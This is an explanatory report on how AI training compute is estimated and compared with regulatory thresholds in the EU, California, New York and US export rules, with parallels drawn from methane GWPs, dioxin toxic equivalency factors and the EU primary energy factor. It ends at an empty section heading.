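# Standard Conversion Factors for AI Training Compute and Risk Scores in Regulation and Accounting

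## What a conversion factor does and where AI rules use one

A conversion factor is a number or formula that turns a measured quantity into the unit a rule or account uses. For example, a haulage company can report its carbon dioxide emissions without measuring exhaust by multiplying the litres of diesel its lorries burned by a standard amount of carbon dioxide per litre. Regulators and accountants now use conversion factors in much the same way for artificial intelligence. They want to know how much computing went into a model, how much energy it consumed and how dangerous it is, but developers mostly hold records of the model's size, the hours their chips ran and the results of some tests. Factors convert these records into the measures regulators and accountants need. Because legal duties start at fixed thresholds, the choice of factor can decide who has to comply.

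A company that wants to sell a language model in the European Union might know that the model has 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and that it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (units of text that are usually a word or part of one). But the EU thresholds that matter to the company are in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. These counts are from a real model, which appears as Model A in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

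### Four steps from a record to a duty

The company starts from two raw measurements, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The Commission's formula multiplies them together and then by six, which approximates the operations that training needs. This gives the regulatory figure, 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The company then compares this figure with the threshold for a general-purpose AI model, 10²³ FLOP. Model A is a quarter below the threshold, so the Commission would not normally place it in that category, which carries the first set of duties.

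A change at any one of these steps can move the company across the threshold. A count of 4.4 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion would be enough. So would a factor of eight instead of six, which would put the same model and records just over, at 1.003 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission can also change the threshold, as it did when it replaced the value in its consultation draft before publishing this one. It helps to know which step a dispute is about, because better data can settle the engineering question of whether six is the right multiplier, but cannot by itself settle the policy question of whether duties should begin at 10²³.

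### The technical terms

During training, a program sets the model's parameters. The model makes a prediction from a piece of text (a forward pass), and the program then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the next prediction (a backward pass). The program repeats this over trillions of tokens, and the total number of operations, counted in FLOP, is the training compute. This count is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers quote in FLOP per second.

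Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips don't run at peak speed the whole time because they have to wait for data and for other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. For example, a GPU with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second performs 150 trillion per second at 50% utilisation. Anyone who estimates training compute from chip records needs a value for utilisation.

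Precision is the number of bits that store each number in a calculation, such as 16 or 8. Chips run 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones but store the numbers less exactly, and regulators differ on whether to adjust for this. The European Commission wants providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. US export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second multiplied by their bit length.

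A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, called the active parameters. The Commission offers its factor of six for some dense language models. A developer who multiplied by the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model would overstate the operations, perhaps by a lot.

### The thresholds and what follows from them

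In the United States, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The federal government instead controls access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the newest of these controls, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

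| Rule | Threshold (duties begin above it) | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, European Commission | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose; the provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Published July 2025; not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification within two weeks; model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
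| SB 53, California Legislature | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Enacted 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; further duties above the same revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
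| US export rule, section 744.24, per Morrison Foerster | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of access for companies based in China and certain other places | The exporter of the chips needs a licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |

These figures differ greatly in legal force, and the 10²³ criterion has the least. A model that exceeds it can still fall outside the category if it does only one narrow task, and an exceptionally general model can qualify with less compute. The European Commission's example of a narrow model is one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines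 for GPAI Models* (2025), a firm that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones, and the provider bears the burden of showing otherwise. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning and some synthetic data generation, so the total can be larger than the figure for the 10²³ test. A provider that can foresee crossing the threshold must notify the Commission before training ends, giving an estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, they count from the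 moment the model crossed the threshold.

California and New York define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither statute gives developers a procedure for showing that a model above that threshold is harmless or unremarkable, or a formula for calculating the number of operations. The conversion therefore matters more than in the EU, and developers have less guidance on how to do it. The main civil penalties apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. They are up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer whose model exceeds 10²⁶ operations has duties under both statutes but does not face those penalties.

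An earlier New York State Senate text used a second conversion, from training compute to dollars. It also required that the compute cost more than $100 million at average published US cloud prices when training began. The amended act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not include this test.

The export limit applies to the capacity of hardware, not the computing done with it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than 12 million TPP of access to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's estimate that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.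 Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review applications case by case, so crossing the limit does not amount to a ban.

Comparing this limit with the European ones requires an assumption about how long the chips run. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the European Commission uses in its examples, 750 H100s would perform 10²³ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months.

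### Two senses of "model-dependent"

A figure can be "model-dependent" because it varies with the AI model. Model C in the European Commission's annex has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as Model A. But its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold that Model A stays under. A good conversion factor would not hide this real difference between the models.

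A figure can also be model-dependent because it varies with the analyst's model of the world, meaning the assumptions that fill in what nobody measured or disclosed. Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 GPU hours according to its model card, the fact sheet that developers publish with a model. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, and arrived at roughly 10²³ FLOP. Without rounding, the product is 1.08 × 10²³, slightly over the 10²³ threshold. An analyst who assumed 40% utilisation for the same model would get 8.6 × 10²², clearly under the threshold. The estimate crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 46%.

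The utilisation assumption hardly matters for Model H, a language model trained for 370,000 hours on faster chips. The Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation, and utilisation would have to fall below 8% to bring the model under the threshold. An uncertain assumption is therefore a legal problem mainly for models near a threshold. An agreed default value would make every analyst report the same figure for Model B, but it would not show how heavily the chips were actually used.

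### Five tests for a factor

From 2027, California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and it lists what the department must consider. Most of the tests below have a counterpart in that list, but the legislature wrote it for thresholds and definitions, so applying it to a conversion factor requires a somewhat different reading.

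A figure is accurate enough for its purpose if it is good enough for the decision that depends on it. The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within 30%. That is easily accurate enough for Model H, but not for a model with a reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whose true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the threshold for systemic risk. Even a perfect count of operations may be a poor guide to what the law is meant to address. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

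Comparability means that two developers who did the same thing report the same figure, and ideally can use it under several rules. California's department must align its definition with a federal one where that fits the statute's purposes. Even the unit currently differs, because the two states count integer as well as floating-point operations, while the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

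Ease of use depends on how much work it takes to produce the figure and how early a developer can have it. The Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check because many small firms have to work out whether they are providers at all. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens is easy to use because a developer knows its planned parameter and token counts before training starts.

It does less well on verifiability, meaning whether someone outside the company can check the result. Anyone can repeat the multiplication, but often only the developer knows the token count. A cloud company that rented out the chips would have its own record of the hours, though probably not of the utilisation.

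California's list omits resistance to manipulation. A figure resists manipulation if a developer cannot lower it without changing something the rule is meant to control. The export rule shows how a drafter can guard against manipulation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites working as a single pool count together, so an operator cannot stay under 12 million TPP by spreading the pool's chips over several buildings. The control also covers changes of use after the original export, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so installing the chips for one customer and later switching to another does not avoid it.

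The tests conflict in the case of utilisation, for example. A fixed value of 50% would be easy to apply, comparable across providers and hard to game, but it would be wrong for many training runs. The Commission instead lets providers use the utilisation they achieved or expect to achieve, and requires them to document their assumptions. That should be more accurate when a provider is honest. But a provider just above a threshold has a strong incentive to choose the lowest value it can defend, and a 30% margin gives it some room to do so.

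## What older equivalence factors show about a single agreed value

Regulators in other fields gave up some accuracy for comparability decades ago by agreeing on multipliers. Climate negotiators use them to add methane emissions to carbon dioxide emissions, food authorities to add up dioxins of very different toxicity, and the EU to compare electricity with gas. Scientists have since found how far off those multipliers were, and regulators often took years to adopt the corrections.

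### Global warming potential

Carbon accounts, including those for AI training, state emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). For other gases they use the global warming potential (GWP), a multiplier that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes for each gas. IPCC (2007) defines it as a ratio of two integrals. Release one kilogram of the gas, add up the heating effect over a chosen number of years, and divide by the same sum for one kilogram of carbon dioxide:

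GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ a(gas) × C(gas, t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ a(CO₂) × C(CO₂, t) dt

H is the chosen period in years, C is the amount of the gas still in the air after t years, and a is the heating effect of each unit of the gas.

The IPCC's latest assessment gives methane from fossil sources a multiplier of 82.5 over 20 years, 29.8 over 100 years and 10 over 500 years. A pipeline leak of 100 tonnes of methane therefore counts as 8,250, 2,980 or 1,000 tonnes of CO2e, depending on the period. The multiplier compares the heat trapped by a tonne of methane with the heat trapped by a tonne of carbon dioxide. It falls over longer periods because methane has a lifetime of only about 12 years. Less than a fifth of the leak is still in the air after 20 years and under 2% after 50, so the methane traps little more heat after that, while carbon dioxide continues to trap it.

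Physics doesn't determine which period is right. The formula gives full weight to every year up to H and none to later years, and the IPCC's 2007 report acknowledged that any such weighting involves a value judgement. Someone worried about the next few decades has a reason to prefer 20 years. In practice, *What is a Global Warming Potential?* (Gillenwater, 2010, since updated) reports that nearly everyone uses 100 years and seldom mentions it. The IPCC no longer recommends any particular measure, on the grounds that the best one depends on what the user wants to compare.

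The IPCC also publishes a measure that compares how much warmer the planet would be at the end of the period, whereas GWP adds up the heat along the way. On that basis the leak comes to 750 tonnes over 100 years, an eleventh of the 20-year GWP figure. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* says that the measures that matter most to policy are also the least certain, because each step from emissions towards actual harm needs more modelling. Temperature is a step closer to harm than accumulated heat, so it seems more useful to measure but is less certain. Even the 100-year GWP of methane has an uncertainty of ±11, which puts the leak between 1,880 and 4,080 tonnes.

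### The GWP* objection

A single total also leaves out when the warming happens. The conversion factor is defined so that 100 tonnes of methane and 2,980 tonnes of carbon dioxide have the same total heating effect over a century. But the methane does most of its heating in the first few decades, while much of the carbon dioxide is still causing warming when the century ends.

This matters most for sources that emit year after year. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a steady source keeps adding to the warming, while a steady source of methane mostly replaces methane that is breaking down and adds much less. According to the IPCC, the 100-year GWP overstates the temperature effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of 3 to 4 over 20 years, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years.

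GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") is meant to correct both errors. It multiplies this year's emissions by 0.28, adds 4.24 times the change in annual emissions over the previous 20 years, and multiplies the sum by the 100-year GWP. Collins and Frame, in *Emission metrics in WG I* (2021), worked through an example with slightly rounder coefficients and a GWP of 27. A new source of one tonne of methane a year counts as 108 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for its first 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. Ordinary GWP would count 27 tonnes every year. Both methods total 2,700 tonnes over a century and differ only in timing.

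Because greenhouse gases differ in how long they cause warming, the choice of metric can change what a climate target achieves. If a country reaches net zero as measured by the 100-year GWP, its contribution to warming typically peaks and then declines, whereas net zero under GWP* roughly levels it off. Targets are also harder to interpret when they combine gases into a single CO2e total, as many national pledges for 2030 do without saying how much of it is methane. For pathways with an even chance of staying below 2°C, the IPCC estimates that this ambiguity amounts to up to 0.17°C, about a fifth of the warming still to come in those pathways.

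GWP* can also make a farm that still emits methane look as though it removes carbon dioxide from the air. With Collins and Frame's coefficients, a farm that halved its methane from 100 to 50 tonnes a year over two decades would report about minus 4,700 tonnes of CO2e. That figure is defensible as a description of temperature, but payments based on it would reward the farm for its high past emissions, while a new farm emitting the same 50 tonnes would face a very large bill. Collins and Frame note that others have questioned the fairness of the new measures, but they attribute the problem to how people use the measures, which they treat as outside the physical science.

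The case for keeping ordinary GWP is mostly practical. GWP gives each gas a fixed exchange rate, so a government can set one limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it. A company can choose between repairing a pipeline and burning less coal without knowing anyone's emissions history. The IPCC judged in 2007 that a policy covering several gases with GWPs was very likely to have advantages over one covering carbon dioxide alone, despite the known faults of GWPs. The Clean Air Task Force, a campaign group, calls the method simplistic but accepts in *Focus on reducing methane pollution from all sources, not distractions over metrics* that policy comparisons need something like it.

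Accounts can avoid much of the damage by listing each gas separately as well as the total. Under the Paris Agreement's rules, countries are to report each gas separately, and IPCC reports increasingly do the same, adding CO2e only as a supplement. A reader who disagrees with the 100-year value can then recalculate the total with another.

### Which methane value the rules kept

The IPCC has revised methane's multiplier in each of its assessments since 1996. Gillenwater lists the values:

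| IPCC report | 20-year GWP of methane | 100-year GWP of methane | 100 tonnes of methane in CO2e (100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 56 | 21 | 2,100 tonnes |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | 2,300 tonnes |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 | 2,500 tonnes |
| 2013 | 84 (fossil: 85) | 28 (fossil: 30) | 2,800 tonnes (fossil: 3,000) |
| 2021 | 81.2 (fossil: 82.5) | 27.9 (fossil: 29.8) | 2,790 tonnes (fossil: 2,980) |

Twenty-five years of research changed the 100-year value by at most about 40%, while switching to a 20-year horizon nearly triples it. The policy choice of horizon has therefore mattered more than the scientific corrections, although the corrections get more attention.

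The small net changes are the result of some larger changes that partly offset each other. Collins and Frame broke down the change from the 2013 report to the 2021 report. New calculations of how methane absorbs heat raised the value from 29.5 to 35.2. Later corrections for atmospheric adjustments, chemistry and lifetime lowered it to 26.4, and a better treatment of the carbon cycle raised it to 27.9. All of these values are within the ±11 uncertainty. An agency that adopted each correction as it came out would have changed its rules several times and ended up with a value close to its original one.

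Negotiators' more pressing reason to freeze the value was that changing it could make an emitter miss a target it would otherwise have met. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1,000 tonnes of methane, and promises to cut its total by 10%. At a multiplier of 21, it starts from 121,000 tonnes of CO2e and can meet the target by cutting 12,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the multiplier is then revised to 28, the starting total becomes 128,000 tonnes and the same cut is only 9.5%, so the company misses its target.

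The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, avoided this by fixing the 1996 values. Countries therefore still counted methane at 21 in the protocol's first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012, although the IPCC had already moved to 23 and then to 25. The Paris Agreement's rules prescribe the 2013 values until its parties agree on later ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the 2013 values for its reporting programme in April 2024, according to its *Revisions of Global Warming Potential Values for the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2024), after the IPCC had already replaced them.

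Negotiators and accountants are still discussing how to compare greenhouse gases. The UN climate convention's scientific advisory body took up the question of common metrics at its 30th session, in 2009, and UNFCCC (2023) records an agreement to keep considering it. The GHG Protocol (2026), which writes a widely used standard for corporate carbon accounts, had GWP values on the agenda of its revision as recently as June 2026.

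Naming the report does not always identify a single value either. The 2013 report gave methane a value of 28 or 34, depending on whether the calculation included the effect of warming on natural stores of carbon. The 2021 report has separate values for fossil and other methane because methane eventually turns into carbon dioxide, which an account may already have counted. If it has, the right value is 27.0, and using 29.8 would count the same carbon twice. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* notes that the relevant passages are spread across three sections and two volumes.

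### Dioxins and toxic equivalency factors

Dioxins almost always occur as mixtures, and some are thousands of times as toxic as others. Toxicologists give the best-known one, TCDD, a toxic equivalency factor (TEF) of 1 and rate the others against it. A laboratory measures each dioxin in a mixture, multiplies the amount by its factor and adds up the results.

J. J. Keller (2023), a compliance publisher, reproduces a US air-quality table of toxicity factors, most of which are powers of ten. A hypothetical sample contains 1 nanogram of TCDD, which has a factor of 1, 4 nanograms of a five-chlorine dioxin with a factor of 0.5, and 100 nanograms of the eight-chlorine dioxin, with a factor of 0.001. The total is 1 + 2 + 0.1 = 3.1 nanograms of TCDD equivalent. The eight-chlorine dioxin makes up 95% of the weight but only 3% of the estimated toxicity, so a limit on total weight would do little to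 limit toxicity.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has convened experts since the early 1990s so that countries would use the same factors. Earlier panels relied heavily on judgement and assigned values in coarse steps, which honestly reflected how little they knew, since potency can differ between experiments, species and types of harm. Some of the data were also bad. The National Research Council's *Toxic Equivalency Factors* describes how supposedly pure samples of certain PCBs, a related group of chemicals, contained traces of much more potent chemicals.

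Van den Berg, Birnbaum and colleagues revised WHO's 1998 list of factors in *The 2005 World Health Organization Reevaluation*. The German environment ministry reports in *New evaluation of toxicity equivalents for dioxins and dioxin-like compounds* that the 2005 factors lowered the calculated toxicity of food by 10 to 20%. The EU had based its limits for food on the 1998 list. Unless legislators lowered the limit at the same time, a fish 10% over it under the old factors would be between 1% and 12% under it with the new ones, even though the chemicals in the fish were the same.

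According to WHO (2022), a panel met in Lisbon in October 2022 to re-evaluate the 2005 factors. It fitted a statistical model to almost twice as many datasets and stopped rounding to coarse steps, but kept the 2005 values for the PCBs with the thinnest data. In trials on breast milk and seafood, the new factors again tended to give lower totals. WHO published them in November 2023, but in April 2026 the EPA still recommended the 2005 list in its *Documents for Recommended Toxicity Equivalency Factors for Human Health Risk Assessments*. The additional data also did not settle what the factors should measure. A published response, *The 2022 revised WHO TEFs for dioxins and dioxin-like chemicals*, stresses species-specific evidence for assessing the risk to humans.

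### The EU's primary energy factor

The third multiplier converts a kilowatt-hour of electricity into the energy that went into generating it. The EU set this primary energy factor at 2.5 in 2006, assuming that power stations turned 40% of their energy input into electricity (1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5). Legislators reduced it to 2.1 in 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/... of 15.12.2022* (2022) reduced it to 1.9, citing technical progress and the growing share of renewable energy. An insulation project that saves a gigawatt-hour of electricity now counts as saving 1.9 gigawatt-hours of primary energy, 24% less than under the original factor.

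Better power stations explain only part of the fall. By convention, the method treats wind and solar power as 100% efficient, nuclear power as 33% efficient and geothermal power as 10% efficient. Before grid losses, a kilowatt-hour of electricity counts as 1 kilowatt-hour of primary energy if it comes from a wind farm, 3 if it comes from a nuclear plant and 10 if it comes from a geothermal plant. A country that got all its electricity from nuclear plants and replaced them with wind farms would cut its factor by two-thirds without burning any less fossil fuel.

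The Commission also had to decide which year the factor should describe. The law required it to use observed data, while some of those it consulted wanted values for 2026 or 2030 because efficiency measures save energy in the future. It chose the average of the 2024 and 2025 values, both still projections at the time. Others wanted the factor to include the energy used to build power stations, but the published method does not mention this.

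The law requires a new revision every four years, and the next is due by 25 December 2026. But a revision changes only the rules that refer to the revised number. The EU's efficiency rules for heaters contain their own copy of the factor, which was still 2.5 in the text that Eurlexa carried in December 2024. The choice of factor can reverse the ranking of two heaters. Leaving smaller corrections aside, a heat pump that delivers 2 kilowatt-hours of heat per kilowatt-hour of electricity scores 80% with a factor of 2.5, which ranks it below a gas boiler at 90%. With a factor of 1.9 it scores 105% and ranks above the boiler.

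### The argument for one agreed value

Pablo Berrutti, an investor who commented on Gillenwater's article, wrote that for comparing companies "comparability trumps accuracy". He would rather see them all use the same GWP, even a disputed one, than each pick the value it considers best. He also wanted them to report every gas separately. Spelled out, the reasoning behind a single agreed value goes roughly like this:

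1. The decision requires someone to add or rank unlike things, so it needs a common unit.
2. The errors that a single value introduces are small enough not to affect the decision, or they cancel out.
3. The value measures what the decision is about.
4. Therefore everyone should use the same value, even where a more accurate one exists for a particular case.

The need for a common unit is clearest for dioxins. If each chemical had its own limit, a fish could be just under every limit and still be dangerous. Emissions trading also needs a common unit, because nobody can swap methane for carbon dioxide without an exchange rate. Climate policy as a whole doesn't need one, because a country could set separate targets for methane and carbon dioxide, much as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, puts gases into separate groups. A buyer choosing between two heat pumps doesn't need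 a primary energy factor, since any value ranks them the same way.

That last comparison is also the clearest example of errors cancelling, because the factor affects both heat pumps equally. Similarly, a wrong GWP doesn't change a company's percentage cut in emissions as long as its mix of gases stays the same. If the company cuts one gas faster than another, the error does affect the percentage, as it did for the company with the 10% promise. With dioxins, an overestimate for one chemical may offset an underestimate for another, but only if no single chemical dominates the sample.

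As with Model B in the Commission's AI guidelines, whether an error matters depends on how close the case is to a threshold. A shift of 10 to 20% is minor beside the uncertainties of toxicology, but it still moves the fish from illegal to legal. For electricity, using an EU average can produce a large error for a country whose power comes mainly from one source. The directive therefore makes the EU factor a default, and member states can use their own if they can justify it.

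People most easily overlook the requirement that the value measure the right thing, because a factor that no longer meets this requirement still produces plausible numbers. The 100-year GWP is a reasonable way to compare the heat that two emissions trap over a century, but it was not designed to show when warming will stop, and it does that badly. If methane emissions fall but stay above zero, the running total in CO2e keeps rising even though the warming from methane may be shrinking. Similarly, the EU's electricity factor describes the average kilowatt-hour, but estimating how much a new heat pump will add to fuel use requires a factor for the power station that increases its output to supply it. That may well be a gas plant, even on a grid with plenty of wind.

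## Estimating the operations in a training run

Six operations per parameter per token is a conversion factor, like the EU's multiplier for electricity, but anyone can derive it by hand and so work out when it holds. The Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by hours and speed, and needs a value for utilisation. The two methods give similar totals for most large language models, but careless use can put the same model at a third of the EU's 10²⁵-operation threshold or at six times it.

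### Why the multiplier is six

A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers called parameters. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one grid after another. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and the model adds the product to a running sum, so the forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token.

The backward pass has two jobs to do at each parameter. One is to carry the error back to the previous layer: the program multiplies the error by the parameter and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations. The other is to find out how the parameter itself should change. For this the program multiplies the error by the input that the parameter received and adds the product to a total for the whole batch of text, which takes two more. With P parameters and D tokens, training therefore needs about

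C = (2 + 4) × P × D = 6 × P × D

This is the formula behind the 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for Model A in the European Commission's annex.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, which can be far larger than the number in the data set. The developer of Model G had 61 billion tokens but ran through them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and the Commission calculates 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, above its threshold for a general-purpose model. Counting each token once would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

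To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a training-time formula with a factor of eight from Nvidia's Megatron-LM training software. Using eight would put Model A just over 10²³ operations. But the Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, so six remains the right multiplier for the legal figure.

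### Where the formula goes wrong

The derivation assumes that the model uses every parameter exactly once per token in the forward pass, and that operations without parameters add little compute. Both assumptions can fail in real training runs.

Developers who fine-tune a model often freeze most of its parameters and change only a few. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass and passes the error back, but the program skips the two operations that would update it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), therefore counts four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six. If a developer trains 1 billion of a model's 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the plain formula gives 6 × 10²² operations, while the corrected count is 4.2 × 10²², or 30% less. The overstatement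 can be larger if the frozen parameters all come before the first trainable one, because the program then does not need to carry the error back through them.

Reused parameters cause a much bigger error in the other direction. Many image models slide a small filter across a picture and apply the same parameters at every position. A filter with nine parameters applied at 224 × 224 positions performs about 900,000 operations in one forward pass, whereas counting two operations per parameter would give 18. Erben and colleagues point out that the work in such models depends heavily on image size, so a parameter count alone is a poor guide to it. The Commission estimated the training compute of its own image generator, Model B, from chip-hours.

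Mixture-of-experts models need only a simple correction: P should be the number of active parameters.

Long texts are harder to correct for. A language model uses a step called attention to compare each token with those before it. The comparisons involve no parameters, so the formula leaves them out, and the operations they take per token grow with the length of the text. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) counts the operations when Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, reads a text of a million tokens. The parameters account for 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations and attention for 4.1 × 10¹⁸. These figures are for a forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations for both parts, so the proportions should be the same in training, and the formula would count about a sixth of the total.

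The Commission tries to exclude such cases by limiting the formula to "large" models. A footnote defines these as models whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Llama 3 405B passes this test easily at a million tokens, with 405 billion parameters against a minimum of about 83,000, even though the formula misses five sixths of the work. The footnote looks like a slip. In a standard model of this kind, the ratio of attention operations to parameter operations is roughly

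text length ÷ (12 × width)

where the width is the length of the list that represents each token. It is the width that ought to be well above one twelfth of the text length. Llama's width is 16,384, which fails at a million tokens, and the ratio comes to 5.1, in line with the operation counts above.

However, developers rarely train on texts that long. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. The ratio explains most of this difference, since attention adds about 4% at 8,000 tokens and 67% at 131,000, for a weighted average of 7%. They recommend the plain formula in most cases and a more detailed one if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

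*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, provides another check. It gives the training compute per token for two of the company's mixture-of-experts models and two dense models, using texts of 4,096 tokens. The table compares these figures with six operations per active parameter.

| Model | Active parameters | Formula, billion operations per token | Count by Zhao and colleagues | Difference from formula |
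|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen-72B (dense) | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

The formula is least accurate for the models with the fewest active parameters, presumably because attention makes up a larger share of their computation. Still, no error exceeds 25%, which is tolerable for a rule whose thresholds are powers of ten, unless the model is close to a threshold.

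### Counting chip-hours instead

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. For Model H's 370,000 GPU hours, the Commission assumed a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%:

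370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

(The annex has 6.5, apparently because the Commission cut off the last digit instead of rounding.)

The hours and the number of chips are recorded, but utilisation usually isn't. The Commission gives no source for its default of 50%, though the value is reasonable. Erben and colleagues put the typical range for language models at 20 to 60%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates that the first LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters reached 49.46%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports a measured 558 trillion operations per second on H100 chips, or 56% of the peak. Utilisation can also vary within a single run, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists it separately for each stage of pre-training.

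Assuming 60% utilization gives a compute estimate three times as high as assuming 20%. If the 50% default gives an estimate between 8.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another value in the 20 to 60% range could move the run across the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The peak speed, H, is also uncertain. Nvidia's usual H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the power-limited version in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* peaks at 800 trillion. Chips typically run 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the choice of precision can double H. Some engineers also measure utilisation against the speed a chip can reach in practice instead of the theoretical peak. The run in *Deep Ignorance* had a utilisation of 70% on that basis, and multiplying that figure by the theoretical peak would overstate the total number of operations by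 a quarter.

A developer could avoid the default by measuring utilisation, and the Commission asks for the value achieved or expected. But utilisation is usually calculated from the architecture-based operation count. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day when training DeepSeek-V3, which is about 1,540 tokens per chip per second. At 250 billion operations per token, each chip performed 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of its 16-bit peak. Because the 250 billion comes from the model's architecture, DeepSeek would only get back the architecture-based total if it used the 39% to estimate operations from chip-hours. Each method can be used to check the other only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as an assumption or the chips' own counters.

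Zhao and colleagues give a second utilisation for the same run, 43.73%. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, and the lower figure includes only those comparisons. The higher figure also includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use. The choice of figure changes the total by 12% for the same chips and hours.

### How far apart the two methods are

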